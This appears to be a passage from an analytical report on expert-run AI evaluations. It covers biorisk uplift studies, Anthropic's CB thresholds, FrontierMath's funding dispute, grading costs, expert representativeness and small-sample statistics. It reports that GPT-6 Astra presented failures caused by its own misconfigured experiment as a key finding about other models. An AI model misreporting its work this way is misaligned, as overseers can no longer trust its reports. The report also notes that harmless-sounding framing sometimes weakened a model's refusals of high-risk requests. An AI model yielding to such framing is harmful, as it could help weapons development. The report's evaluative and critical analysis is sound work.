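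Both panels also estimated how likely each complete plan was to succeed. The table shows their average estimates for plans written or revised with the model:

| Type of plan | Estimated outcome | Technical experts | Operational experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Delivery | 11% | 23% |
| Biological | Delivery | 7% | 25% |
| Biological | Mass casualties | 2.6% | 19.6% |
| Radiological | Delivery | 23% | 25% |
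| Nuclear | Delivery of material | 8% | 14% |

The panels nearly agreed about the radiological plans, but for the biological plans the operational experts' estimate of mass casualties was more than seven times the technical experts'. Adding graders wouldn't remove this difference between professions. A biologist may see a scientific mistake that an intelligence officer would miss, and each may assume too readily that the parts of the plan outside their own expertise would work.

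The result can then depend on how the panels are combined. Gupta and colleagues compared the lower of the two panels' averages with a threshold based on past attacks. The threshold for mass casualties from biological plans was 4%. The technical experts' average of 2.6% fell below it, but the average of the two panels, about 11%, would have exceeded it. Using the lower average is defensible because an attack has to succeed both technically and operationally, but it makes the study less likely to find that the threshold has been exceeded.

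For their main measure, Gupta and colleagues compared plans made with and without the model and found material uplift only in the radiological scenarios. Amazon changed the model and reported that it no longer exceeded the thresholds. Amazon was judging its own product, though the graders' blinding gives some protection against favouritism. Gupta and colleagues don't report how often the graders disagreed enough to need another expert, which would help anyone planning a similar study.

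### Anthropic's biology thresholds

Developers use this evidence to decide what safeguards a model needs, and they publish their evaluation results in system cards, the reports they issue with new models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and that the VCT was among the three most common.

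When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out, based on its evaluations, that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. It described the protections as a precaution. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards that year for the same reason. Under this approach, a high test score can justify adding safeguards without proving that the model is dangerous, but a result like the novice trial's couldn't justify removing them, because it doesn't rule out a substantial effect.

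Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and a model reaches it by functionally replacing the rare experts needed to develop them. Anthropic placed three of its 2026 models between the two:

- For Claude Mythos 5, in June, Anthropic called the judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.
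- For Claude Opus 5, in July, Anthropic judged that the risk was no greater than for Mythos 5 and applied the same protections as for the earlier Opus 4.8.
- For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic held its judgement "with some uncertainty".

The VCT is of little help with the higher threshold because, once models outscore every specialist who took the test, it can't measure how close they are to replacing the best specialists. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already warned in February 2026 that ruling out its next threshold might soon be difficult or impossible. More of the decision therefore depends on the opinions of very few people.

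*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written by outsiders, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but criticises the evidence. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also estimate that, in one automated task, Anthropic gave its human participants two to ten times the resources it gave the model. A developer that wants to avoid costly safeguards has little reason to look for the model's best performance, so tests that understate the model's ability are a bigger worry here than a model trained on the test questions.

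The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the wording of the threshold for novel weapons has also changed, from AI that could "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic's finding about Mythos 5 without safeguards seems to meet the old wording. There is a reasonable case for the change, since nearly any capable model might significantly help someone, but a company that raises a threshold as its models approach it should expect outsiders to ask for an independent check.

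Reflection AI also reached a reassuring conclusion, but for different reasons. It rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", partly because comparable open-weight models were already available, even though Beam far outscored the experts on the VCT and had the highest score of the 13 models on the test about dangerous pathogens. The rating may be right about how much risk Beam itself adds, but if every developer compares its model with the last one released, the total risk can grow a lot without any model receiving a worse rating.

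### What secrecy costs

FutureHouse could challenge Humanity's Last Exam because the questions were public, but only a small group of people can do the same with the VCT. SecureBio has acknowledged disputes over the answer key, but a virologist who read about them could not look up the questions to judge who was right. Readers also can't tell how much of GPT-5.5's measured error rate of 48% comes from the model's mistakes and how much from errors in the key.

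Keeping the questions secret doesn't fully prevent models from being trained on them either, because the companies being tested have access to them. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes an Anthropic system card in which the company says that major developers share the VCT through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Sharing the test makes their results easier to compare, but outsiders have to trust that nobody trained on the questions.

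Evaluations other than benchmarks are often even harder to check. Epoch AI argues that only benchmarks have published results that can be clearly interpreted, because developers or organisers usually release some example questions. For expert interviews and uplift trials, a system card may give a score without enough detail for readers to tell what participants had to do.

An outside assessor with private access can fill part of this gap. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for a week before its release, and three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours questioning the model by hand. They found that it usually refused high-risk requests, but a harmless-sounding explanation could sometimes weaken the refusal. Some refusals also contained useful information, which a simple count of refusals would have missed.

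SecureBio has published rules to protect this work from the companies it assesses. It accepts no funding that depends on its results and keeps control of its methods and conclusions. Developers see its public reports in advance and can ask it to remove confidential business information. The rules are sensible, but the same organisation writes the leading test, keeps the answer key and assesses the models, so a mistaken idea about what makes virology difficult could affect all of its findings.

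Virologists who had no part in writing the VCT could check the test without making it public. They could answer a random sample of the questions under secure conditions, discuss their objections with the original reviewers, and publish only the share of answer keys they still disputed. Finding enough qualified people would be difficult, since many of the obvious candidates have already written questions for the test or taken it as part of the human baseline.

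## What the work costs, who pays and what that encourages

An outside check of the virology test would take many hours of specialists' time, which is the main expense in most expert evaluations. Organisers rarely publish a full budget, but they have published enough prices and hours for a rough comparison. That comparison helps explain why only some tests get careful checking.

### Expert time and computing

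The $500,000 in prizes for Humanity's Last Exam averages $200 for each of the 2,500 public questions, not counting staff and review costs. But under the rules in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, only 550 questions won money, so at least 1,950 of the public questions earned their writers none. Spread over all of the roughly 13,000 questions the models failed to answer correctly, the prizes average about $38 per question.

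First Proof spends its experts' time mostly on grading. In June, 30 referees worked for two days on 39 answers, which is 60 person-days, or about 1.5 per answer. Abouzaid and colleagues gave each referee modest research funding but don't say how much. For a market price, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives a median advertised rate of $90 an hour in early December 2026 for mathematics and science work open to US residents. With eight-hour days, the whole round of refereeing would cost:

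60 days × 8 hours × $90 = $43,200

That is about $1,100 per answer. The computing for all four systems cost $9,116, or $234 per answer.

When a model gets one prompt per problem, refereeing its answers costs far more than producing them. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten answers cost $117 to produce and, at the same rate, about $11,000 to referee. The harness from the University of California, Los Angeles was the most expensive system at $4,799, and refereeing its answers would still have cost more than twice as much. On some individual problems, computing cost nearly as much as refereeing, as with the geometry problem on which ProofCouncil spent $951 without success.

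By October computing was cheaper. First Proof reports $1,888 for ProofCouncil's nine correct answers and $36 for GPT-6 Astra's seven, or about $210 and $5 each. ProofCouncil's two extra answers therefore cost $926 each. The organisers worry that prices like this could shut some mathematicians out of basic research. Spending more didn't guarantee correct answers, since the open-weight system used about $2,000 of computing and solved nothing. The refereeing again took 30 people two days.

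OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of professional work on a computer, relies on hired experts. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which call for products such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. The professionals who wrote the tasks had 14 years' experience on average. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared each model's work with a human expert's, with neither labelled.

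A grader's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average, worth $86 at median wages. A professional's own work cost $361, while GPT-5's cost about 76 cents, or 474 times less. Checking the model's work therefore cost more than a hundred times as much as generating it. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated the cost of having a professional review GPT-5's attempt and redo the task whenever the attempt wasn't good enough. This was only 1.18 times cheaper than having the professional do the task alone. With GPT-4o, whose work was even cheaper to generate, it would have been cheaper for the professional to work alone from the start.

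| Evaluation | What the money buys | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Prizes, per public question | $500,000 / 2,500 | $200 |
| First Proof, June | Refereeing, per answer | $43,200 / 39 (at an assumed $90 an hour) | about $1,100 |
| First Proof, June | Computing, per answer | $9,116 / 39 | $234 |
| GDPval | First expert review of a task | 109 minutes at median wages | $86 |
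| GDPval | Computing, per piece of work by GPT-5 | $361 / 474 | $0.76 |

The cost also depends on whether the organiser pays experts once or for every new model. Experts wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam once, and a program can mark each new model's answers for very little. For GDPval, OpenAI collected 1,980 comparisons for each model, nine per task. At $86 each, these would cost about $170,000 per model. The true cost could be lower, because graders sometimes ranked several pieces of work together and presumably got faster when they returned to a task. It could also be higher, because experienced professionals earn more than the median wage.

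The cost of human grading creates a strong incentive to automate it. OpenAI trained a model to imitate the graders, and it agreed with them 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between two humans. OpenAI still recommends human graders and withholds automatic grades for some tasks.

### What experts can earn elsewhere

An organiser that wants physicians or mathematicians now has to compete with companies that hire them to train models. Recruiters have advertised up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

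These rates are near the top of the market. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* puts the median for all kinds of work at $50 an hour, based on 3,262 advertised rates on 5 December 2026. Red-teaming and safety roles open to US residents have a median of $90. The platform makes a big difference. For medicine and nursing, AITraining.jobs lists medians of $180 an hour at Handshake AI and $37 at Invisible. (Some of that gap may be due to hiring in different countries, and an advertised rate is not necessarily what anyone earns.)

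At $90 an hour, the average prize of $200 would buy a little over two hours of a scientist's time. That may cover writing a good question but leaves nothing for checking it. If a proper check also took two hours, checking the 2,500 public questions alone would have cost $450,000 and nearly doubled the budget. Later audits found many faults, so the organisers should probably have bought fewer questions and checked them better.

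### What each kind of reward encourages

Humanity's Last Exam awarded prizes for questions that several models had answered incorrectly, which encouraged difficulty more directly than correctness. A simple improvement would be to hold back part of each prize until an independent expert has solved the question.

Offering authorship costs less than offering prize money and seems to attract contributors well, since so many of the questions won no money. It also puts a name on each question, which should discourage careless work. But one accepted question was enough to become a co-author, so contributors had little reason to spend a week perfecting it.

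Paying people works better when the work is dull, since few would spend 109 minutes checking a stranger's spreadsheet for recognition alone. GDPval's tasks received an average of five human reviews each, about 6,600 in total, and graders had to justify their rankings in detail. Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, could skip verifying an explanation if it would take more than five minutes. GDPval's graders still agreed only 71% of the time, so paying for careful work doesn't eliminate differences of taste or judgement.

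Hired experts are also in a weak position to object to how the work is done, and those who urgently need the next contract are less likely to tell a client that its rubric is bad. The Chinese ifeng feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (*Their new job is teaching AI to replace them*, 2026) follows a writer who lost work to AI and joined Mercor, which sells expert-made training data. The writer had to accept monitoring software. The project stopped without warning two days after the writer started, and a supervisor announced a few days later that it was cancelled. Most of the workers in the feature asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

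First Proof's modest grants seem to attract people who care about the subject for its own sake. Its referees wrote long reports on which proofs were badly explained and whose work the systems had failed to credit, though they must have been careful partly because they knew the reports would be public. A professor can manage two days at a university, but might become less willing if developers wanted a new round every month.

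Employers often cover the cost of expert work that appears to be unpaid. When journalists graded AI assistants for the European Broadcasting Union, their newsrooms supplied the time. If each of the 2,709 answers took an hour, the grading took about 340 working days, worth about $135,000 at $50 an hour. Broadcasters had a direct interest in the subject, which helps explain why they were willing to pay. Volunteers without an employer's support, like many of the people who lined up at DEF CON, are more likely to take part because the work interests them and may not stay for the tedious parts.

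### FrontierMath and its undisclosed sponsor

The best-documented dispute over money concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. The non-profit Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see both the problems and the solutions, apart from a held-out set. (Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had funded a pilot.)

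On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, up from a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. On the same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but it still did not disclose in the paper who owned the problems or could see them.

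In January 2025 a blog post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, pointed out that many of the more than 60 contributing mathematicians hadn't known about the funding either. They had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not to email the problems or put them in shared online editors. These precautions made sense for keeping the problems away from AI companies, but OpenAI already had most of them. A comment on the post cites job advertisements offering $300 to $1,000 per problem, which would total $90,000 to $300,000 for 300 problems. Some contributors would probably have refused the work at any of these prices had they known about OpenAI's access.

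Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI accepted the blame in a reply. Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from revealing the funder or its access until around the time of o3's launch, and that staff had told some mathematicians, but not systematically, that an unnamed AI lab was paying. Epoch AI later added that the agreement never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The two accounts are compatible, but the second makes the failure to tell every contributor harder to excuse, since hearing of even an unnamed sponsor would have prompted people to ask about access.

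The protections against misuse were also weaker than they first sounded. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. One contributor replied that a written promise wouldn't be very reassuring either, because outsiders could hardly check it. Besiroglu mentioned a held-out set that OpenAI hadn't seen, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician wrote elsewhere that the team was still developing that set. He added that the team couldn't vouch for o3's score until it had tested the model independently. Under the final arrangement, OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions for a set of 50 problems.

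Access to the problems can help a developer even if it keeps its promise. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, and luck moves each version's score up or down by about 2.5 points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be nearly 4 points above the typical one, so if the company keeps that version, its published score will be too high. This effect is far too small to explain a jump from 2% to 25%. But a company that can run the test whenever it likes can also use it to choose training methods, which gives it an advantage over rivals that don't have the problems.

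It is still uncertain whether OpenAI gained much from its access. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI could see with its results on the rest. In Tiers 1 to 3, the easier part of the benchmark, the model solved 52% and 42% of these problems, respectively. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it solved 25% and 55%. Epoch AI says neither difference is statistically significant.

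The held-out sets are too small to show whether there is an advantage. Epoch AI withheld solutions to only 53 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, so the ten-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points either way and could reflect no advantage or a fairly large one.

### What Epoch AI changed

Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they agreed to take part, and to disclose both publicly. It has kept at least the promise of public disclosure. The GPT-5.4 results came with an exact account of OpenAI's access, which is more useful to readers than a vague acknowledgment. OpenAI could see all 290 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions.

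Ownership changed with the next project, a collection of unsolved problems launched in July 2026. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes it as developed independently and owned outright by Epoch AI. Anyone may buy access to the programs that check proposed solutions. This is fairer than exclusive access, although OpenAI was the only buyer at the launch. Epoch AI says its main cost is paying mathematicians, and the sales help to cover it.

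None of this guaranteed that the original problems were sound. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 135 of the original 350 problems were corrected and 12 were removed, 42% in total. Because nearly all the problems were secret, few outsiders could have found these errors earlier. OpenAI could have, and it had a reason to report any faulty answer key that made its own models look worse, but its competitors couldn't see the problems.

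### Experts who train the models they test

Many of the people best qualified to test a model can also earn money by improving one. According to ifeng's feature, Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor is also recruiting for evaluations. Its *Geophysics Expert* advertisement on AITraining.jobs offers $80 to $90 an hour for designing and reviewing benchmarks based on mineral exploration.

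An expert who works on both training and evaluation can distort a result without cheating. Suppose a physician writes training rubrics that reward long lists of warning signs, and later writes similar rubrics for a benchmark. A model trained on the first set will do well on the second, partly because it has learned that physician's preferences, which patients may not share. It is unclear how common this is, because neither the platforms nor the benchmark organisers publish how much their workforces overlap.

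Mercor has a related conflict of interest, because it sells expert data and also publishes benchmarks. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that only 208 of 923 occupations have a task covered by at least five benchmark questions. The map is useful and the gaps are probably real, but Mercor benefits when developers conclude that they need more expert data.

Asking experts to declare their interests, the usual safeguard, fails when they don't know what those interests are. The writer in ifeng's feature never learned whose model the work was for, because managers referred only to "the client". First Proof's temporary ban on AI-company work for people who contribute problems is stricter, but a ban like that excludes more experts as the work spreads. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, another data-work platform.

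### Professionals who judge a competitor

Radiologists who grade an AI model's radiology reports, or journalists who grade its news summaries, may later have to compete with it for work. That could make them grade harshly, but so could their knowledge of the job, and readers can't tell which is the cause from the score alone.

GDPval partly tests whether graders mark down models that might replace them. Its graders came from the occupations at risk, and they rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons, so they evidently didn't reject machine work on principle. But the blinding was imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Claude tended to write in the first person, and that Grok sometimes gave its own name. If graders had recognized and unfairly marked down just a tenth of the work that deserved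 to win or tie, the true figure would have been about 53%, and the headline result would have been that the model matched professionals.

OpenAI had other experts regrade cases that GPT-5 had lost, and they preferred the model's version in about 23% of the ratings. This is similar to the ordinary rate of disagreement between graders, but it isn't good evidence against bias, because OpenAI doesn't report regrading the cases the model had won. Regrading both would show whether graders' mistakes tended to favour the humans. It would also help to include some graders who understand the work but don't do it for a living, such as the clients who normally buy it.

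OpenAI paid for the benchmark and still published results that ranked Anthropic's model first. This is good evidence that it reported honestly in this case, though a company could influence results by choosing which tasks to include or when to publish.

### Organisers who need the next model

Organisers can't buy access to a model before its release, so they depend on the developer to provide it. Early access lets them publish when interest in the model is high, and some tests also need privacy guarantees or a version without safeguards. The developer can refuse any of these next time, which gives organisers a reason to soften their criticism.

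Epoch AI's position is typical. It had early access to GPT-5.4, and its *Funders* page lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including a FrontierMath data audit for OpenAI in 2026. Epoch AI says it looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners. Its GPT-5.4 post is some evidence of that independence, since it reported the record score but also that the model solved none of the unsolved problems, and that one new success seemed to rely on a 2011 paper that shortened much of the work. But readers can't tell when an organiser has softened a report or decided not to write one.

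Access is much less of a problem for models already on sale. Computing for First Proof's whole June round, including rented servers, cost less than $10,000, and GPT-6 Astra's ten answers in October cost $36. An organiser that can wait for the public release doesn't need the developer's help to get access. It still needs money for experts, and much of that now comes from developers too.

### How well the remedies work

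Disclosing funding takes little effort and helps readers judge how it might affect an evaluation. FrontierMath's current notice lets outsiders compare results on problems OpenAI could see with results on problems it couldn't, which wasn't possible when o3 came out. But experts need to know about the funding before they agree to take part, and FrontierMath's contributors learned who had paid only after OpenAI owned their problems. The amounts matter too. Epoch AI's page doesn't give prices for its commercial work, so readers can't tell how badly losing OpenAI as a client would hurt it.

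Pooled funding can protect an organiser if no single contributor is essential. First Proof has several kinds of donor, but its published accounts of its funding don't show how much each one gave, so it is hard to tell how well it could survive losing one. An organiser with a long list of donors can still depend on one of them. Epoch AI lists about $50 million in donations with stated amounts, and about 96% of that came from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's funding considerably reduces Epoch AI's dependence on AI companies, since its October 2026 grant of $22.7 million is more than ten times the highest estimate of FrontierMath's cost in the comments on the 2025 post. But Epoch AI would be in financial trouble if Coefficient stopped giving.

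When organisers run the tests themselves, a developer can't report only its best attempt or quietly add human help. Epoch AI can likewise run FrontierMath without relying on a company's own figures. Running the tests is cheap, since First Proof's servers in June cost less than $35. But running a test fairly doesn't help if the questions are bad or the sponsor has already seen them.

The most effective remedy is probably a written commitment to publish the results, whatever they are. In June, First Proof required entrants to let it publish their outputs, logs and code, and it set the date in advance, so an entrant embarrassed by its results could not block publication. Epoch AI had to ask OpenAI before it could name its sponsor, and the report by the testers at the CAMLIS conference was never published.

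First Proof publishes everything, so it can't reuse its problems and needs new ones for every round. Refereeing each round costs about $43,000 at $90 an hour. That is a quarter of the rough estimate for having GDPval's experts grade one model, but it covers far fewer answers.

None of these commitments covers experts who unknowingly train the model they later test. To address this, the data companies would have to tell workers whose models they had worked on, if necessary after the project ended. An organiser could then keep those workers from assessing answers from that developer's models without excluding everyone who has done this kind of work.

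## Whom the experts represent and how far the results generalise

Even careful, well-paid experts with no conflicts of interest can produce a result that holds for little beyond the test itself. Every evaluation uses only a sample of the experts who could have written or graded it, the tasks people might give a model, and the model versions in use, each with its own settings. A headline such as "AI beats virologists" generalises from all three samples.

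How much the choice of experts and the choice of problems affect the results depends on the subject. A different thirty referees would probably have reached much the same verdicts on First Proof's June answers, because mathematicians mostly agree on whether a proof is correct, but a different ten problems could easily have changed the scores. The choice of experts mattered far more in Singapore's nine-country test for bias, because people disagree about what counts as a stereotype.

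### Who volunteers

Organisers often report how many countries their experts come from, which reveals little about how evenly the experts are spread across those countries. The nearly 1,000 contributors to Humanity's Last Exam came from 50 countries, but that count would be the same even if 950 of them lived in one country. Questions had to be in clear English, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, so the exam can't show whether a model would serve a Brazilian chemist equally well in Portuguese.

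The way organisers recruit also narrows the group. SecureBio looked for virologists at an American society's annual meeting, which favours people who work in the United States or can afford the trip. A similar skew among First Proof's contributors hardly matters for a proof, but it could matter in virology, because laboratories differ in their equipment and habits, so the most likely reason for a failed experiment may differ too.

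The experts' seniority affects any comparison between models and humans. If the virologists who took SecureBio's test were about as experienced as those who wrote it, "expert level" means the level of someone who recently finished a doctorate. The head of a large laboratory might have scored higher, or lower after years away from lab work.

Experts' attitudes to AI are harder to correct for. A mathematician who agrees with the Fields medallists may refuse to write problems for AI companies, while an enthusiast may spend several weekends writing them. The prizes in Humanity's Last Exam probably attracted people who enjoy finding models' mistakes. Organisers could at least ask each expert how much they use AI and report whether heavy users grade differently.

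### A benchmark in 141 language varieties

*Global PIQA* (2025) is one of the broadest attempts to recruit beyond the usual countries. More than 350 researchers in over 65 countries wrote or corrected questions about everyday life, covering 141 language varieties. The researchers were volunteers, and the organisers offered co-authorship to anyone whose questions they used.

The benchmark has two parts. In the first, 146 groups wrote questions directly in their own languages about topics such as local food, tools and customs. Each question has one right and one wrong answer. The organisers kept 100 questions for each of 136 varieties, and native speakers checked 97.8% of them more than once. Most groups worked without AI. Sixteen let a language model draft questions, and the two that reported how many drafts they kept discarded about 80% and 85% of them.

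The second part has 103 questions, each with four possible answers, translated from English into 131 varieties so that scores are easier to compare. Even plain questions could not always be translated. The organisers dropped one about melting and dissolving sugar because at least 25 varieties use the same verb for both. They also removed two questions about compass directions from the version in Ekpeye, a Nigerian language with no words for north, south, east or west.

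An English-only test would not have shown how much scores varied by language. Some commercial models averaged over 90% across languages on both parts, but on the translated questions no model scored above 33% in Ekpeye, where random guessing would get 25%. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest open-weight model tested, averaged 88.1% in European languages and 60.5% in sub-Saharan African languages.

The two parts also help to separate knowing a language from knowing how its speakers live. In Lingala, spoken in central Africa, the best models scored 92% on the translated questions and 72% on the local ones. The real gap is wider than 20 points because the local questions have only two options, which makes them easier to guess. If a model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer, those scores correspond to knowing about 89% of the translated answers and 44% of the local ones. However, the local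 questions vary in difficulty between languages, and with 100 questions, a score of 72% is compatible with a true rate from about 63% to 80%.

*Global PIQA* still drew largely on researchers in language technology, so a language without such researchers had little chance of being included. A farmer or market trader who speaks Lingala might have written very different questions. One group checked that its questions sounded natural by reading them aloud to parents and grandparents, which is a simple way to reach people outside universities. The organisers describe the questions as snapshots from the people who wrote them that don't necessarily represent whole cultures. The benchmark also covers many languages but a narrow range of tasks, with none in medicine, law or research.

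### Exam questions and real work

Experts write about what they know, so the choice of experts often determines the choice of tasks. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam and engineering 4%, partly because the organisers wanted to test reasoning that they consider useful in many subjects. But the mix of subjects affects which model ranks first.

Suppose one model gets 70% of mathematics questions and 40% of other questions right, while a second gets 50% of both. If 41% of the questions are mathematics, the first model scores about 52% overall and leads by two points. If only 10% are mathematics, it scores 43% and trails by seven.

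Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. In Lee's breakdown of that index, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but Fable 5.1 leads on software engineering by 167 to 164. A company that wants help with code and looks only at the overall score would choose the weaker model for coding.

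Benchmarks also leave out most of the tasks people do at work. The data seller Mercor counts 18,797 tasks in American occupations and finds that the 29 benchmarks it examined cover 924 of them, or about 5%. These benchmarks reach 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations, but only 12 of 89 in Mercor's healthcare practitioners group.

An exam question also comes with everything needed to answer it, whereas people at work have to find the right files, notice what is missing and decide when the result is good enough. Epoch AI tested these skills by giving AI models its own staff's tasks.

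In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Each result was judged by the criteria for employees' work, and its score was the share of those criteria it met. A score below 100% meant a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back.

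Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a mistake that an exam would be unlikely to reveal. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two scored about the same on Epoch AI's own index. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

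No model met the standard, partly because of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. It had removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. Removing such tasks makes sense for tracking what models can't yet do. But if an employer removes each task once a model masters it, anyone judging by the remaining tasks will always conclude that nothing can be automated.

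Epoch AI is also a single employer, and it does AI research. Nine days after Epoch's November results, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. They chose fields where they expect frontier models to be most valuable and left out others, such as government and real estate. Both rankings could be right for their own tasks, so a test of "real work" has to specify whose work it covers.

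### How much ten problems can show

Even if the tasks are of the right kind, there may be too few of them. In October ProofCouncil solved nine of First Proof's ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. A confidence interval gives a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. The simplest formula works badly for small samples and would put ProofCouncil between 71% and 109%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this:

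(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of correct answers, n is the number of problems, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Nine correct answers out of ten give an interval of about 60% to 98%, and seven out of ten give about 40% to 89%. On this evidence, ProofCouncil might solve nearly every problem of this kind, or only slightly more than half.

The formula also treats the ten problems as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones. First Proof's contributors chose their problems and the organisers screened them, so the interval accounts for chance but not for any bias in the selection. More questions would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct such bias. GPT-5's score of 25.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions, has a margin of only 1.7 percentage points either way, but that margin doesn't account for the exam's large share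 of mathematics or for errors in its answer key.

The two systems can't be told apart on these results. Their intervals overlap a lot, but overlap is the wrong test because both systems attempted the same problems. A problem that both solved or both failed doesn't show which is better, so a paired comparison uses only the problems that one system solved and the other failed.

ProofCouncil failed one problem, so either it solved two problems that GPT-6 Astra missed and Astra solved none that ProofCouncil missed, or it solved three that Astra missed and Astra solved the one that ProofCouncil missed. If the systems were equally good, each problem that only one of them solved would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur 50% of the time in the first case and about 63% in the second. First Proof's October round is therefore almost no evidence that ProofCouncil is better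 than GPT-6 Astra alone.

With more problems, pairing can change the conclusion. Suppose that system A solves 70 of 100 problems and system B solves 60:

| | Systems mostly succeed on the same problems | Systems succeed on different problems |
|---|---|---|
| Both solve | 58 | 40 |
| Only A solves | 12 | 30 |
| Only B solves | 2 | 20 |
| Neither solves | 28 | 10 |
| Chance of a split this uneven if A and B are equally good | about 1% | about 20% |

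The scores are identical in both columns, but only the first gives good evidence that A is better. Readers can't do this calculation from two percentages, so organisers need to publish which problems each system solved, as First Proof does. An organiser with a secret test could publish a table of passes and failures without revealing the questions.

### Why 3,000 answers can count as 275

The European Broadcasting Union's study, by contrast, collected thousands of answers to only 30 main questions. Answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. If a death toll changes every few hours, all the assistants are likely to get it wrong in every language, so the hundredth answer adds little to the first ten.

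A standard correction uses the within-question correlation, which measures how much more alike two answers to the same question are than two answers to different questions. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if they always receive the same verdict. With n answers in total, m answers to each question and a correlation of ρ:

effective number of answers = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Take 3,000 responses to 30 questions, 100 for each, and assume a correlation of 0.1. This value is an assumption for the sake of illustration, and nobody has measured it for the broadcasters' study. The result is:

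3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 3,000 / 10.9 ≈ 275

So the 3,000 responses would carry about as much information as 275 independent ones. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed correlation: it would be about 504 at a correlation of 0.05 and about 144 at 0.2.

The broadcasters' headline figure of 45% is based on 2,709 answers. If every answer is treated as independent, the margin of error is about 2 points either way. With a correlation of 0.1, it is about 6 points. Even this is probably too small, because some newsrooms graded more strictly than others, so answers from the same newsroom were also related.

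Recruiting more newsrooms would barely have helped. With 30 questions and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size can never exceed 300, however many answers the organisers collect. If the same 3,000 answers had covered 100 questions, with 30 answers each, they would have been worth about 769 independent answers. The organisers had good reason to keep the list short, since every newsroom had to know each story well, but the short list made the overall rate less certain.

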